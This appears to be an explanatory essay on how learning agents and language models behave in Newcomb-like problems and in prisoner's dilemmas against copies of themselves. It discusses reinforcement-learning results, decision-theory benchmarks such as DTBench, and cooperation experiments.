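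The result depends on whether the predictor foresees each act or knows only the policy. If it foresees each act with 90% accuracy, a learner that tries two-boxing usually finds the box empty and learns to one-box, as Kosoy said it would. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. A learner that stops experimenting early may also keep one-boxing because it never discovers the extra $1,000.

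In other games, the ratifiable policy can rank anywhere from best to worst. In a version of Death in Damascus where survival is worth 10 and fleeing carries no penalty, the ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and averages 5. But a learner that takes its top-rated act 99% of the time can't settle on that policy. It favors one city until its results there are bad enough, then switches to the other, and averages only about 0.2.

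Bell and colleagues also describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time. It averages −3, the worst possible average, while always playing rock would produce only draws. In the experiments, the learners moved from one favorite move to another instead of settling. Bell and colleagues suspect that such learners never settle in this game but haven't proved it.

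The learner scores acts while its policy, and so the chance of each prediction, stays fixed, whereas Bell and colleagues score policies and let the predictions change with them. Both scores count the same reward and come from one problem repeated indefinitely, so the two-boxing learner's low average doesn't show that it was pursuing something other than money. It doesn't refute CDT either, since a causalist can say that the learner found the better act every time. But a designer who wants the money should be worried, because training an agent on its winnings can leave it with a policy that wins very little.

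### An agent that scores policies

A designer could avoid this problem by having the agent score policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It can have imprecise credences, and it chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst environment it considers possible.

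In their Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. One-boxing is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. At 90%, always one-boxing averages $9, compared with $2 for always two-boxing. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas EDT one-boxes without modeling the causal structure properly. The score can't show this, since an agent following EDT would have won just as much. The agent also had nothing to learn, because its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They designed it to compare policies and let the predictions vary, and calculating that way favors one-boxing.

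Another of their experiments shows how much scores depend on the choice of cases. An agent repeatedly picks one of two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% lever also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent had a median total regret of 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds only a 1% chance had a median regret of 609.6, but one that gave them the correct 99% chance did as well as the cautious agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent's regret was 39.6 and a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs had a regret of 0.4. A test that used only risky worlds would not have shown that the cautious agent does worse when such worlds are rare.

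### Questions with and without right answers

Language models learn partly from text that includes arguments about Newcomb's problem, so researchers can question them about it. In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a dataset of multiple-choice questions for this purpose. The capability questions ask, for example, what CDT would recommend in a given situation, while the attitude questions ask what the model itself would do where CDT and EDT disagree.

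One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on the answers to questions of the first kind, since both accept that EDT recommends one-boxing. To mark answers to the second kind right or wrong, the researchers would have to decide which decision theory is correct, and the score would assume that theory. Instead, they report how often a model's answers match EDT's recommendations.

The current version of the dataset, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, mostly original ones by Oesterheld, according to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks progress in AI. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, so these questions now do little to distinguish the best models. The index combines them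 with two other tests and leaves out the attitude questions.

In the 2024 study, models that did better on the capability questions also tended to give more EDT answers to the attitude questions, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post from early 2026, reports that one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on MMLU, a broad academic test, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Anthropic found the same relation between capability and attitude in its newer models. Capability scores and agreement with EDT both rose when a model had more computation for its answers.

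The models that understand the theories best are the ones that favor EDT, but the post lists possible causes other than EDT being right. For example, the training text may favor one-boxing, or the people who rate models' answers may find it more thoughtful. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the post, about 39% of them chose two boxes, more than chose any other answer. Someone who treats the models' preference as evidence for EDT has to explain why the philosophers' preference isn't evidence for CDT.

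Each model answers a range of questions from the dataset, and its score is how often its answers match a theory's recommendation. Nobody wins any money, so the score doesn't measure which procedure performs better. It also averages over whichever problems the dataset contains. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis that generates variations on Newcomb-like problems by algorithm, reports 93.8% for models on EDT questions and 48.7% on CDT questions. With a gap that large, the overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

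### Whether the models favor EDT or FDT

A model can give a high rate of EDT answers without accepting EDT. In a discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, members of the dataset's team explained that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all the attitude questions. The dataset has few questions like the smoking lesion problem, because defenders of EDT deny that their theory forbids smoking in realistic versions. The two theories differ in a few cases, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail. The share of EDT answers is a hackable proxy for agreement with FDT, because a model could raise it by paying the blackmailer.

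Anthropic looked for signs of FDT in the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the trend toward EDT may really be a trend toward FDT.

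The 12 cases are the informative ones, but the dataset has no expert labels for FDT, so they rely on the model's own view of what FDT recommends. One was the stock-trading version of XOR blackmail. The model identified the problem, cited Yudkowsky and Soares's recommendation to refuse, and wrote that the expected answer was no. It could have written this from memory of the literature without agreeing with the recommendation.

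The team's analysis of Claude Opus 4.7 fits Anthropic's suggestion less well. The team found 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so the model departed from both. One of these questions resembles the smoking lesion problem, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, which the team thinks neither theory recommends.

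The team left another 16 answers out of this count because the questions also test something else. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that her code will produce an agent that behaves more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone might give it because of their view of what assistants owe their users.

### Changing the prize

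*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that seven models from different companies all one-boxed when asked for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. Two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes when asked whether they would change their minds if the opaque box could hold only $1,001.

The switch looks like a move toward CDT, but EDT recommends it too. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the averages are:

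- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

With a prize this small, one-boxing has the higher average only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. DeepSeek calculated these averages and took both boxes. Grok 4 got roughly the same results but took only one. The post calls Grok's answer more principled, but if Grok's figures are right, its choice conflicts with CDT, EDT and FDT. Grok would still score higher than DeepSeek on a questionnaire that counted every one-boxing answer as support for EDT.

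The test was small, and the author warns that wording such as "personal" may have affected the answers. Changing the payoffs is still a useful method, because a model that has only learned that one-boxing is a respectable answer will often repeat it when the payoffs no longer favor it.

### Games against similar models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled 10 decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

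Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and cooperated more as similarity rose, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%, which is hard to reconcile with either CDT or EDT.

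The score here is the rate of cooperation. Kundu and colleagues varied the reported similarity and kept the game and its payoffs the same. The cooperation rate alone can't reveal a model's decision theory, because it also depends on how the model interprets the reported similarity. Many models treated a similarity of, say, 70% as a 70% chance that the other player would make the same choice, but they had to guess what would happen the remaining 30% of the time. Most assumed that the other player would then defect. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did.

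The guess makes a large difference. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. With b as the chance of a match, a follower of EDT compares:

- **If a player who doesn't match defects:** $1,000,000 × b for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, so she cooperates when b is above 0.1%.
- **If a player who doesn't match does the opposite:** $1,000,000 × b for cooperating with $1,000 × b + $1,001,000 × (1 − b) for defecting, so she cooperates when b is above 50.05%.

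Two followers of EDT could therefore act differently at 30% similarity because of their beliefs alone.

Some of the cooperation doesn't seem to depend on evidence about the other player. Three of the models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the score described how different the players were instead of how similar.

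The models' written reasoning is evidence about their values as well as their decision theory. Another language model checked it for 17 kinds of justification and found that the players nearly always appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the players' combined payoff. If the reasoning reflects what drove their choices, they mostly cooperated because they expected to gain from it, and concern for the other player had little influence.

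These results can't show whether models act on the attitudes they state, because the questionnaires and the games mostly used different models. For example, ChatGPT 5.2 one-boxed, but a different model, GPT 5.4 mini, defected against players it was told were identical to it. To test for consistency, researchers would need to give the same model both the questions and the games, with the same stakes and the same information about the other player.

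In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), knowing that the other player was a copy helped models in games that rewarded matching choices, but not in games where the two had to choose differently. Two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, and they have no way to tell which one should deviate. A test that included only games of the first kind would overstate how well models play with copies of themselves.

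### Training against copies

Bell and colleagues' theorem implies that training could also make agents worse at cooperating with their copies. When a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, so that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns $1,000 more than cooperating whatever the shared policy is. A value-based learner that keeps experimenting can therefore settle only on defection, and each copy gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 each would get if both cooperated.

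Anthropic mentions a related argument that reinforcement learning may push language models toward CDT, because many algorithms reinforce the acts that cause a high reward. Its models' attitude scores have moved away from CDT. The argument could still be right, because the models also learn from text and may have had little training against copies of themselves. The scoring method would also matter, as Oesterheld found for approval-directed agents.

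Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium that covers both the learner's standard and the one its designers might use to judge it. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, so a learner trained against its copy settles on defection. If b is 1, the only equilibria are the policies that pay best when both players follow them, so the copies cooperate. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium when b is 0.1%. But a learner that scores its acts with its policy held fixed behaves as if b were 0, even against an exact copy.
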